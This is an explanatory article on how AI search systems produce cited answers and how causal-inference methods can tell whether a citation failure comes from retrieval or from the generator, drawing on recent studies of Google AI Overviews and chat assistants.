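# Retrieval or generation: finding the cause of citation failures in closed AI search systems

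## How a cited answer is produced and what outsiders can see

AI search systems answer questions in prose and attach links to web pages as evidence. The most widely seen example is Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the ordinary search results. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity do much the same in a chat window. These systems usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds documents and a large language model writes the answer with those documents as input. The search component, including its index and ranking, is called the retriever or search backend, and the language model is called the generator. Both contribute to the finished answer, but readers see only the prose and the links.

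Few readers check the links, so a bad citation can go unnoticed for a long time. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which only 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked one of its sources.

### From question to answer

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. One was a parent's question about whether to call a doctor after a child has bumped their head. The AI Overview included the instruction to keep the child awake, which none of its cited pages contained. Google does not publish how its system produced that instruction, but studies of other products and of openly built pipelines make the general process fairly clear.

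The first step is choosing whether to search. The generator receives the user's message, the earlier conversation and the provider's hidden instructions, and outputs either a call to the search tool or a direct answer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. An answer written without a search rests entirely on parametric memory, meaning what the model can state from its training alone.

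If a search does take place, the generator usually writes the queries too. It turns the conversation into one or more short search strings, which for the parent might be "child hit head when to call doctor". In chat logs donated by 613 users, Amani and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 queries per prompt for Claude and about 4.6 for Grok. Nearly all the queries had fewer than 15 words, although most prompts had more than 20. Details get lost in this step. If the parent wrote that the child is eight months old and the query omits the age, every later step is based on a slightly different question. The generator can also search again using terms from the first results, so it may write queries and search several times for one answer.

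The retriever takes each query and returns candidate pages from its index, a stored catalogue of part of the web. It cannot return a page that is missing from the index, however good the page is. In the donated logs, DeepSeek received about 5 addresses per query and ChatGPT 14. Reddit and YouTube dominate the results that ChatGPT and Grok receive but are absent from Claude's.

Ranking then puts the candidates in order, and only the top of the order goes further. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, writes this compactly. Retrieval returns a set $R$, ranking turns it into an ordered list $\pi(R)$, and the generator produces an answer $Y$ and citations $C$ from the question $q$ and the first $k$ items of the list:

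$$(Y, C) = g(q, \pi(R)_{1:k}, u, e, t, \varepsilon)$$

Here $u$ is the user's circumstances, such as language and location; $e$ is the engine; $t$ is the time; and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The formula includes chance because asking the same question twice can produce different answers with different links.

An entry in a ranked list is only an address, so the system has to fetch the page, strip away menus and scripts, and cut the remaining text to fit the generator's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Tian and colleagues studied 949 pairs of pages from a research benchmark. Both pages in a pair answered the same query, but the engine had cited only one, and a language model diagnosed why the other was not cited. In 23.6% of pairs the diagnosis was technical, such as a blocked download or text locked inside a script. Human annotators agreed with 84% of the model's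 labels in a sample, so the share is approximate. The text left after this step is the retrieved set, the exact wording that reaches the generator. For example, if a hospital page gives the right advice on head injuries in its last paragraph and truncation removes that paragraph, the generator never receives it.

The generator then writes the answer, using the question, the retrieved set, the provider's instructions and its own parametric memory. Nothing in the prose marks which of these a sentence came from. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and compared each with the text of the pages. For 30–46% of all claims, the citation directly after the claim supported it. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% had support only in pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. At least 15% had no support in any page. These unsupported claims probably came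 from memory, though they could also have come from pages that the researchers failed to download.

The last two steps are attachment and display. In attachment, the system links particular points in the text to the available sources. In display, it shows those links as footnote numbers, source cards or a side panel, sometimes behind a button. Links can fail even at this stage. For example, Gemini routes some of its links through a redirect service, and Chen and Koudas (2026) found in *What Drives AI Citations?* that some of the redirects had expired by the time they tried to follow them.

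### Kinds of citation failure

A fabricated citation has an address that never worked, such as a link to a head-injury leaflet that the hospital never published. A dead link alone does not prove fabrication, because the page may have existed once. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They class the link as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as hallucinated if it holds none. The archive has gaps, so some real pages will be counted as hallucinated. Using the same categories, Amani and colleagues found that only 1–2% of cited addresses were hallucinated.

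In a suitability failure, the system cites the wrong kind of page for the question. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a personal blog cited for a medical question. The same blog might be suitable for a question about cooking, so the paper's scoring table rates each type of publication by the subject of the question. The paper separately scores a related problem, mismatch of purpose, such as citing a sales page for a factual question.

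In a fidelity failure, the cited page exists and may be a good source, but it does not contain what the sentence attributes to it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives examples. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while a cited page described a flyby that never enters lunar orbit. Another named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, but no cited page mentioned AXS. Fidelity depends on whether the cited page supports the sentence, so a citation can fail even when the sentence is true, as may well be the case with AXS.

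The researchers also measured how common such failures are in a current product. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they sent 55,393 trending queries to Google and received 7,583 overviews. They split these into 98,020 single claims and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to compare each claim with the text of the pages that the overview cited. Of all claims, 11.0% lacked support: 7.0% appeared in no cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. Human annotators confirmed 98 of the model's verdicts in a sample of 100.

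For these queries, the true rate is probably somewhat lower than one in nine. The researchers did not download pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar platforms, and many of the failing claims appear in overviews that cite such a page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also cause false alarms, because the page changes after Google produces the overview and before the crawler arrives. The figure also covers only one kind of query and one way of checking. Two thirds of the queries concerned sport or entertainment, and most were only a few words long. Agnoli and colleagues used much longer health questions and estimated that 56.7% of cited statements had support (95% interval 45.3% to 68.6%), after correcting for a classifier that was stricter than human coders.

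### Three ways of attaching a citation

Which failures can occur depends partly on when the citation is added to the answer. In the simplest design, the generator writes the citation markers as it writes the sentences. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) describes each marker as a local choice based on the text so far and the available evidence. This design allows every kind of failure. The marker may point to the wrong document, or the sentence may come from the model's training rather than a retrieved document and carry a marker anyway. If the generator writes out web addresses instead of choosing among numbered documents, it can produce one that does not exist. If the retrieved set includes an unsuitable page, the generator may cite it.

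In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) reverse the order by selecting the supporting passages before writing the answer. Their system copies relevant passages from the documents, groups them so that each group can fill one sentence, and then writes each sentence from its own group, whose passages become the citations. In the prompting version, a text search drops any passage that does not occur in a source, which rules out invented sources. The system can still select a passage from an unsuitable page or write a sentence that departs from its passages.

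They tested this with a first-generation Gemini model. In long answers to questions, an automatic check found support for 78.7% of sentences with selecting first, or 89.3% when planning and writing shared one step, against 49.8% for a system that cited while writing. In summaries of several documents, citing while writing did best, with 88.7% of sentences supported, against 79.5% for selecting first and 72.8% when planning and writing shared one step. Selecting first leaves less room for error but does not rule it out.

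A system can also write the whole answer first, then look for a source for each sentence in a second pass. If that pass chooses only among pages returned by a search, the addresses are real. But because the sentence was written before its source was found, the system can easily mistake a page on the same topic for one that supports the claim, so fidelity failures are the obvious danger. Saxena and colleagues compared citing during and after writing, mostly on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the reference citations, while citing afterwards scored 75% and covered 74%. Across all their datasets, human annotators found citations that were invented or came from outside the reference collection in 41% of cases for citing during writing and 37% for citing afterwards.

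Research systems mostly search before they write. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) classifies 58% of the approaches that use outside evidence as searching first, and 18% as writing first and looking for evidence afterwards. Readers of a commercial product's answer cannot tell which method produced it, because the finished answer can look the same either way.

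### What an outsider can observe or replace

In an open pipeline, which a researcher assembles from available parts, every step is code with an input and an output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines such a pipeline in seven stages, from query construction to a cited answer, with a record of the passages used. The researcher can save the output of any stage or replace one stage without changing the others. Commercial assistants allow much less of this, and how much varies by provider.

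| Step | Open pipeline | Typical commercial assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Query writing | Observable and replaceable | Often observable; open to influence through instructions |
| Search over the index | Observable and replaceable | Result addresses sometimes observable; index hidden |
| Ranking | Observable and replaceable | Order sometimes observable; rules and scores hidden |
| Extraction and truncation | Observable and replaceable | Usually hidden |
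| Answer writing | Observable and replaceable | Answer observable; choice limited to the provider's models |
| Attachment of citations | Observable and replaceable | Links observable; method hidden |
| Display | Observable and replaceable | Observable; under the provider's control |

Outsiders have obtained the queries and results in two ways. Amani and colleagues used logs that users donated under European data protection law. Chen and Koudas repeated their questions through the providers' APIs, which showed the searches, the ranked pages and which of those pages were chosen. Outsiders find it harder to replace a step than to observe it, but Amani and colleagues were able to swap instructions between OpenAI's models. With its own instructions, o4-mini ran searches for 634 of 1,000 prompts, compared with 478 when it was given those of GPT-5.3-chat.

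The most serious gap is that outsiders cannot see the set of sources the system retrieved. Researchers instead download the cited pages themselves, but these copies are late and incomplete. Seo and colleagues recovered pages from 58.3% of 396,670 addresses. Google's ordinary results are not a substitute either. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

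The overview about the child's head could therefore have been produced in several ways. Perhaps no retrieved page mentioned keeping a child awake, and the generator drew the advice from its training data. A retrieved page may also have contained the advice, but the system cited a different one. A vaguer query may have missed the page that would have corrected the advice, or truncation may have removed the relevant paragraph.

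Agnoli and colleagues faced the same uncertainty across their whole sample. Overviews without any citation scored about the same as overviews with citations on physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness (40.4% against 39.2%). This is consistent with answers written mainly from memory, citations added after the fact, or sources that were out of date, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right. Each calls for a different repair, so fixing a bad citation requires knowing which stage should have been different.

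## What it means for retrieval or generation to cause a failure

Saying that the search caused a bad citation means that the same generator would have cited properly if it had been given other documents. That claim is about an answer the system never produced. Statisticians and philosophers have developed ways to define and test such claims, and most of their work applies to AI search.

### Four versions of one answer

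Let $r$ be the retrieved set and $g$ the generator, and let $Y(r,g)$ equal 1 if the citation fails when $g$ answers from $r$, and 0 otherwise. For an answer that has already failed, let $r_0$ and $g_0$ be the retrieved set and generator that the system used, and let $r_1$ and $g_1$ be repaired versions of them. The system ran only one of the four possible combinations, so the only observed value is $Y(r_0,g_0)=1$.

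The notation comes from the statistician Donald Rubin's potential-outcomes model. Nobody can observe the same unit both with and without a treatment, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. For example, a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend that same year on the old one.

In an invented example, a visitor asks whether the town museum is open on Mondays. The retrieved set contains the museum's home page, which gives no opening hours, and an old travel blog whose author wrote that the museum opens every day. The generator writes "The museum is open on Mondays" and links the sentence to the home page. The repaired retrieved set also includes the museum's page of opening hours. The repaired generator links a sentence only to a suitable page that supports it, and otherwise tells the visitor that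 it could not confirm the hours.

| | Original generator, $g_0$ | Repaired generator, $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Original retrieved set, $r_0$** | Links the claim to the home page: fails | Gives no hours and no link: does not fail |
| **Repaired retrieved set, $r_1$** | Takes the hours from the new page and links to it: does not fail | Takes the hours from the new page and links to it: does not fail |

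Only the top left cell happened. The other three have to come from an experiment or an assumption.

Experiments are easier here than with pupils, because anyone who controls the pipeline can save the retrieved set and run the generator again. Holland lists two conditions for learning from such a rerun. The result must not depend on when the run takes place, and the earlier run must not affect the later one. Language models can fail the first condition, because the same input can produce different links. If the original pair fails in only six of ten reruns, one good answer after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. The experimenter has to run every combination several times, including the unrepaired one, and treat $Y$ as a probability. Another option is to average over many questions, which estimates how often a repair helps but does not identify the cause of any single failure.

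Holland also insists that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. "The generator caused the failure" is therefore incomplete without saying what would replace the generator. If the replacement always links to the first page in the list, and the home page comes first, the museum citation fails again and the test seems to show that the original generator was not the cause. Likewise, replacing the search system with oracle retrieval, which supplies the documents known to contain the evidence, can fix failures that a slightly better commercial retriever would not.

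The choice of alternative has a large effect in practice. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs of agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as search. For each step, a model proposed three replacements, and the researchers held the step responsible if at least one turned the failure into a success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs. The other runs may well have had a responsible step too, since a fourth replacement might have worked. On the two benchmarks that involved web search, the researchers predicted each replacement's outcome instead of rerunning the remaining steps, so those verdicts are weaker than the ones for programming tasks, where they executed the code.

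### Four types of failure

Suppose that repairing both stages does cure the failure, so that $Y(r_1,g_1)=0$. The two single repairs can then turn out in four ways.

| Type of failure | Better retrieval alone, $Y(r_1,g_0)$ | Better generator alone, $Y(r_0,g_1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-only | 0 (cured) | 1 (still fails) |
| Generator-only | 1 (still fails) | 0 (cured) |
| Either repair works | 0 (cured) | 0 (cured) |
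| Both repairs needed | 1 (still fails) | 1 (still fails) |

Either repair works in the museum example, but small changes to it produce the other types of failure. If the original generator links to the home page regardless of which documents it receives, retrieving the opening-hours page does not help, and the failure is generator-only. If instead the provider requires a link in every answer, the replacement generator has to cite the travel blog when given the original documents. The blog is an unsuitable source for opening hours, so the failure is retrieval-only. If both changes apply, the failure can be fixed only by making the two repairs together.

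Epidemiologists use the same scheme for people exposed to two hazards. *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology* (Howard and Webster, 2012) lists all sixteen ways a person could respond. Eight of them include illness when both hazards are present, which corresponds to a citation that has failed with both stages unrepaired. Four of the eight are the types above. In a fifth, no repair fixes the citation. In the other three, at least one repair works on its own, but making both repairs brings the failure back. This could happen if the new generator cannot process the format of the new documents.

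In retrieval-only and generator-only failures, one stage is clearly responsible. The other two types, "either repair works" and "both repairs needed", have no such stage, because swapping the words "retrieval" and "generator" in their rows leaves the values the same. A rule based only on these values would have as much reason to pick the generator as to pick retrieval.

There is a close parallel in the philosophy of actual causation, which studies the causes of particular events. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. If the fire needs both matches, stopping either arsonist saves the forest, just as either repair saves the citation. If one match is enough, saving the forest requires stopping both arsonists. Under the simple test of causation, a match causes the fire only if the fire would not have happened without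 it. When one match is enough, neither match meets this condition, and the fire seems to have no cause. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow other factors to be set to values they did not actually have when applying the test. With the second match unlit, the fire does depend on the first, and the same holds in reverse, so each match counts as a cause. By their definition, both faults are causes in both of the symmetrical types of citation failure.

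Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls Halpern and Pearl's successive definitions of actual causation by far the most influential, but says dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. The symmetry does not depend on which definition is used.

Scoring responsibility numerically also leaves retrieval and generation tied. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a factor's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that factor. When repairing either stage alone would fix the failure, the outcome already depends on each stage, so $N=0$ and both score 1. When both repairs are needed, one stage must change before the outcome depends on the other, so $N=1$ and both score 1/2. The scores are not shares of a total, since they add up to 2 in the first case.

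A provider can still blame the generator in the museum case, on the grounds that a generator should never link to a page that does not support the sentence. That rule is reasonable, but it is the provider's judgment about what each stage ought to do and does not follow from the four values of $Y$.

Failures without a single responsible step seem to be common in agent systems. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failed runs in which earlier annotators had marked one decisive error, and found the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had attempted the task several times, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error. In the other five, one agent had given a bad instruction and another had carried it out badly. The count is the team's own judgement, and it supports their case for a different method, which measures whether the proposed repair works instead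 of whether the diagnosis matches the label.

### Cause, share and cheapest repair

Discussions of bad citations often conflate three questions: what caused a particular failure, what share of all failures each stage accounts for, and which repair would cost least. The values of $Y$ for one answer show only what caused that answer's failure.

Suppose that out of 100 failures, 30 can be fixed only by better retrieval, 20 only by a better generator, 40 by either one, and 10 only by both together. Better retrieval alone would fix 70% of the failures, and a better generator alone would fix 60%. These shares add up to 130% because the 40 failures that either would fix are counted twice, while the 10 that need both are not counted in either share.

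Epidemiologists know this effect well. In *On the evolution of concepts*, Pearce and Greenland (2022) describe a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in which 35 fall ill, some because of smoking, asbestos or both. Without smoking, 30 of the 35 would have stayed well, and without asbestos, 25 would have. These figures overlap because 21 people became ill only through the combination of both. The figure for smoking therefore doesn't imply that only the other five cases involve asbestos. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar mistake in breast cancer research, where writers took a share of about 25% for the major risk factors to mean that the other 75% was not understood.

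A stage's share of failures can also change when the stage itself does not. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that the strength of one component cause depends on how common its partner causes are. Suppose the provider in the invented example installs the better generator first, and it adds no failures of its own. That leaves 40 failures, and better retrieval would prevent all of them. Retrieval's share has risen from 70% to 100%, although retrieval has not changed. A claim such as "70% of citation failures come from retrieval" therefore holds only for the generator in use at the time.

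$Y$ does not include the cost of each repair, so it cannot identify the cheapest one. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that captioned photographs in three steps. A detector listed words for what was in the photograph, a language model wrote candidate captions, and a reranker chose one. The researchers paid online workers to correct the output of each step, fed the corrections back into the system, and measured how much the final captions improved. The gains were 18% for the detector, 3% for the language model and 27% for the reranker. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker.

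*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) describes an image-captioning system that produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a photograph without a blender. The detector had listed a blender with low confidence, the language model had written an implausible sentence about it, and the reranker had picked that sentence. The paper uses the case to ask which component a team with a limited budget should improve first. The team can answer that without deciding which component is to blame for the error, as long as it knows what each repair costs and how many captions it would fix.

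The easiest way to fix a citation failure may be a poor one for the reader. In the museum case, deleting every unsupported link would probably take less work than extending the search index, and it would remove the citation failure, but the visitor would still not know whether to come on Monday.

### Hard cases

**Truncation removed the supporting passage.** The retriever found the right page, but the system cut it off before the supporting paragraph. Because $r$ is the exact text that reached the generator, the missing paragraph is a defect in $r$. If restoring it fixes the citation, the retrieved set caused the failure, even though the index and ranking worked correctly, and a new search engine would not help. The system may have cut the page because the generator accepts only short inputs. In that case, switching to a generator that accepts more text also changes $r$, so an experimenter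 who wants to test the generator alone has to give both models the same shortened text.

**The generator wrote a poor query.** Suppose the generator left the town's name out of the query and the search returned another town's museum. The documents were wrong, but the generator was the reason. It affects the citation in two ways: directly, by writing the answer, and indirectly, through the queries that determine the documents. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, supplies the tools for separating the two. Write $R(g)$ for the retrieved set that results when $g$ writes the queries. Replacing the generator everywhere has the total effect

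$$Y(R(g_1),g_1)-Y(R(g_0),g_0),$$

where $-1$ means that the replacement cures the failure. The natural direct effect comes from giving the new generator the documents that the old one's queries found:

$$Y(R(g_0),g_1)-Y(R(g_0),g_0).$$

The natural indirect effect comes from giving the old generator the documents that the new one's queries would find:

$$Y(R(g_1),g_0)-Y(R(g_0),g_0).$$

If the old generator cites correctly when given the right museum's page, the indirect effect is $-1$ and the query was the problem. In the notation $Y(r,g)$ this looks like a retrieval failure, but the generator is what needs repair.

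Pearl distinguishes these natural effects from the controlled direct effect, $Y(r,g_1)-Y(r,g_0)$, in which the experimenter chooses $r$. The two can differ, as in one of Pearl's examples, where a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has no effect when aspirin is held at the untreated level of zero, but it has one when aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, a new generator may cite better than the old one when both receive carefully chosen documents, but no better when both receive what the old queries found. Measuring natural effects in patients would require testing the same people with and without the drug, but in an open pipeline a researcher can save one model's search results and pass them to another.

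**Search returned only weak sources, and the generator cited one instead of abstaining.** Which stage caused the failure depends on how the evaluator treats an answer without a citation. If abstaining is acceptable, a more cautious generator would have avoided the failure, and so would a better search if a suitable page exists. If no such page exists, the failure is generator-only because no search could have returned better sources. If the evaluator requires a cited answer, abstaining is also a failure, and only better retrieval helps. A study that doesn't specify how it treats abstaining can move failures from one stage to the other by changing its scoring.

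**The page changed after the system indexed it.** The generator received an old copy that supported the sentence, but a reader who follows the link finds new text that does not. The citation is faithful to the text in $r$, so it fails only when checked against the live page. A fresh copy would have prevented this failure if the page changed before the answer, but neither stage could have delivered text that was written afterward. Seo and colleagues scored fidelity against copies that they had crawled themselves, so their method cannot distinguish a stale copy from a sentence that the generator made up.

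Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which depends on the facts, from blame, which also depends on what someone knew or should have known. In their example, a patient dies from a side effect of a doctor's treatment, but the doctor may deserve no blame if nobody knew about it. Similarly, a generator that turns an outdated page into a sentence helps produce the failure, but its input may not have shown that the page was outdated.

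### The premises of the two-stage view

All of this assumes that retrieval and generation are distinct stages, but someone has to draw the line between them, and the verdict depends on where they draw it. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgements of actual causation are subjective in that they depend on the choice of model. Oxygen cannot be identified as a cause of a forest fire in a model that has no variable for it. Likewise, the truncation step cannot be identified as a cause in a model with only $r$ and $g$. Adding a variable for that step solves this problem but creates more combinations to test. Seo and colleagues note that in commercial products the division of labour between the search backend and the model is opaque, so outsiders may not know where to draw the line.

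Each stage must also be replaceable on its own. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, every equation represents a separate mechanism that an outside action can change without altering the others. Nushi and colleagues require the same of their captioning system, and add that people must be able to understand what passes between the components in order to correct it by hand. People can understand the text of a retrieved page, so it meets this second requirement.

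The last premise is that the definition of a failure must not specify which stage caused it. If an evaluator blames the search for every unsuitable source and the generator for every unsupported sentence, search will appear to cause all suitability failures only because of how they were labeled. In the museum example, the generator could have declined to cite the blog, and better documents could have prevented the unsupported sentence.

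### Systems that search repeatedly

One can object that there is no single $r$ to hold fixed when a system searches several times for one answer, because the retrieved documents depend on what the generator wrote, and the generator's next query depends on those documents.

In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) measured how often AI search systems recover from a false search result. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini questions that need a chain of searches, planted a false fact in the results of one search, and let the system continue. About 70% of answers were still correct when the false fact was in the first or second search, but only 27% were when it was in the third. The underlying collection of documents stayed clean, so recovery was easier than it would be if the error were in the index itself.

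For the answers that failed, the researchers compared two ways of finding the planted fault. One repairs a single search, keeps the later searches unchanged, and asks for a new answer. The other repairs the search and lets the system redo everything after it. Both methods try the searches in order and stop at the first repair that restores the correct answer. When the fault was in the first search, the two did about equally well, finding it in 88% and 92% of 91 failures, respectively. When the fault was in the second search, keeping the later searches found it in 59% of 51 failures, and redoing them found it in 14%.

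In one of their cases, the system had to name the president of the country that had set up a truth commission with Indonesia. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of the second search, and the system reported that it could not find the president's name. Keeping the later searches correctly identified the second search as the cause of the failure. Redoing them identified the first, probably because restarting from there also replaced the corrupted results of the second. A language model that read the record of the run chose the third.

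As the objection shows, "the retrieved set" is too coarse for such systems, but the definition can be made finer. Halpern and Pearl handle feedback by giving events time stamps, so that influence runs only forward. Each search and each piece of writing then becomes a separate variable. Three rounds of searching and writing give six variables, each either original or repaired, and so 64 combinations instead of four. In practice an investigator tests only a few of them for each failure, and has to state whether the later steps stayed fixed or ran again, because Pothuru and colleagues found that this choice alone can change the answer.

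### Models trained together with their search tool

A harder objection applies when a provider has trained a model to work with one particular search tool. The model may have adapted to that tool's format, ordering and even typical mistakes. It may therefore do badly with a different tool, and the experiment would then measure the mismatch between the two rather than the quality of either.

Nushi and colleagues found an example of this in their captioning system. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. Correcting an input can therefore expose a weakness that the earlier error had hidden. This happened even though the components were trained individually,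 and joint training gives components more opportunity to depend on each other's errors.

$Y(r_1,g_0)$ is still well defined in such a system. It records whether the citation fails when the current model receives those documents, which a provider needs to know before changing the search without changing the model. It doesn't show what would happen if the provider also retrained the model for the new search, because retraining produces a different $g$. To find that out, the provider would have to compare the old search and model with the new search and model, and that comparison doesn't show whether either stage alone caused the failure.

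An experimenter can also reduce the mismatch by replacing one passage in the retrieved set and leaving everything else as the tool delivered it. This keeps the input closer to what the model was trained on than replacing the whole retriever, which changes the format, number and order of the results as well as their content. The result is easier to interpret, but it applies only to that passage and is little evidence of how the model would perform with another search engine.

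## Why comparing finished systems cannot isolate the stage

Two systems can have the same citation failure rate for different reasons. Suppose one finds adequate evidence for 60% of its citations and always uses it well, while the other always finds adequate evidence but uses it well only 60% of the time. If a citation fails whenever the evidence is missing or misused, both systems fail on 40% of their citations, and an evaluator who sees only the finished answers will give them the same score. But a perfect search engine would fix every failure in the first system and none in the second.

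Collecting more answers does not help. Let $p$ be the share of citations for which the search supplies adequate evidence, and $u$ the share of those in which the generator uses it well. The evaluator observes only the success rate

$$s = p\,u.$$

If $s$ is 0.6, any $p$ from 0.6 to 1 is possible with some value of $u$. Checking a million more citations would measure $s$ more precisely but leave $p$ and $u$ as uncertain as before. Comparing another system adds one new success rate and two new unknowns.

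A comparison is more informative when two generators receive the same documents, because they then share the same $p$ and the ratio of their success rates equals the ratio of their values of $u$. If their success rates were 60% and 45%, the second generator would use evidence three quarters as well as the first, although $p$ could still be anywhere from 60% to 100%. With commercial products, however, it is hard to know whether two generators received the same documents.

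### Ten models, the same questions

CiteTrace, a dataset that Seo and colleagues released in May 2026, shows how much can be learned by comparing finished products. The researchers took 11,200 question titles from 28 Stack Exchange communities on subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and programming. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they sent every question to ten models from five providers, with the same short instruction to search and answer. The models produced 112,000 answers containing 1,271,046 citations, and the researchers could download and score 761,495 of them.

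GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, classified each citation, and the researchers converted its labels into scores from 1 to 5 for fidelity, suitability and alignment. Alignment is how well the page's purpose fits the question. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure. On fidelity, a sentence that the page supports scores 5, and one whose main claim appears nowhere on the page scores 1.

GPT-4o-mini's fidelity labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 90.5% of 200 sampled cases. The fidelity threshold is lenient in that a sentence contradicting its source scores 3, which does not count as a failure, though only 1.1% of citations were of this kind.

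Overall, 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on alignment. Suitability failures were more common for pages on medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than for other subjects (21.1%). Because most answers contain several citations, most answers had at least one failure. The share ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 96.1% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

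| Provider | Models | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations that could be scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.9% | 31.3% | 80% |
| Perplexity | Sonar, Sonar Reasoning Pro | 28.2% | 30.5% | 72% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 31.9% | 31.4% | 41% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without reasoning | 41.6% | 24.7% | 51% |
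| OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini | 43.8% | 11.7% | 71% |

Anthropic's models had the fewest fidelity failures and nearly the most suitability failures, and OpenAI's had nearly the reverse. In one example, GPT-5 stated that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited an archived page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The citation scored 5 for suitability because the page is an official source, but 1 for fidelity because the figure is not on it. When asked why people should avoid exercise after giving blood, Haiku 4.5 repeated a sentence from a fitness app's blog almost word for word. That citation scored 5 for fidelity and 1 for suitability.

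The contrast could come from the search engines, with one finding official pages and the other finding blogs, or equally from the generators, since GPT-5 may tend to cite official pages and then add its own interpretation.

### How much the provider explains

The researchers argue that the search engine is the cause, mainly based on an analysis of variance. They calculate that providers account for 96.5% of the variance in alignment, 96.1% in suitability and 88.3% in fidelity. They conclude in their introduction that this variance "traces to the provider's search infrastructure rather than to model capability".

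These percentages are shares of the variance between the ten models' average scores, and they leave out all the variation among citations by the same model. Imagine five schools with two classes each. The ten classes' average marks differ slightly, but the two classes in each school have almost the same average, so schools can explain 96% of the variance between class averages. Pupils in the same class may still differ widely, and knowing a pupil's school would then be little help in predicting the pupil's mark.

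Differences between providers account for about 3.9% of the variance in suitability across citations, calculated from the published figures. The analysis reports a sum of squares of 44,370 for these differences. A sum of squares measures spread by adding up squared distances from an average. The total for all citations is approximately the number of citations multiplied by the square of the standard deviation. For suitability, that is $761{,}495 \times 1.22^2$, or about 1,133,000.

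| Score | Sum of squares between providers | Between models of one provider | Total across citations | Provider's share of variance between models | Provider's share of variance across citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability | 44,370 | 1,823 | 1,133,000 | 96.1% | 3.9% |
| Fidelity | 152,431 | 20,222 | 2,279,000 | 88.3% | 6.7% |
| Alignment | 1,994 | 72 | 777,000 | 96.5% | 0.3% |

For each of the three scores, more than nine tenths of the variance is between citations by the same model, and comes from the question, the page, the sentence and chance. For example, Anthropic and Perplexity have almost the same suitability failure rate over the whole dataset, but on a question about futures contracts on the VIX, an index of stock market volatility, Anthropic's citations averaged 4.08 for suitability and Perplexity's averaged 2.00. The researchers say the provider effect is visible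 in this question, but Perplexity's average is based on three citations.

Asking the same question again might also have produced different pages. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that studies of citation quality usually treat each answer as a reliable measurement, without testing whether the cited sources change between runs. Such variation has little effect on averages over 11,200 questions, but it does affect single examples.

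The provider matters even though it explains only 6.7% of the variance. A reader who moved from a product with 43.8% fidelity failures to one with 12.9% would notice the difference. The share is small because most citations score either 5 or 1 on fidelity, and when outcomes are nearly all-or-nothing, even large differences between groups explain little of the total variance.

The larger percentages also need a baseline. Each of the five providers supplied two models, and pairing the ten models at random would account for about 44% of the variance between models on average (four of the nine degrees of freedom). The observed 88–96% is well above that, so models from the same provider resemble each other.

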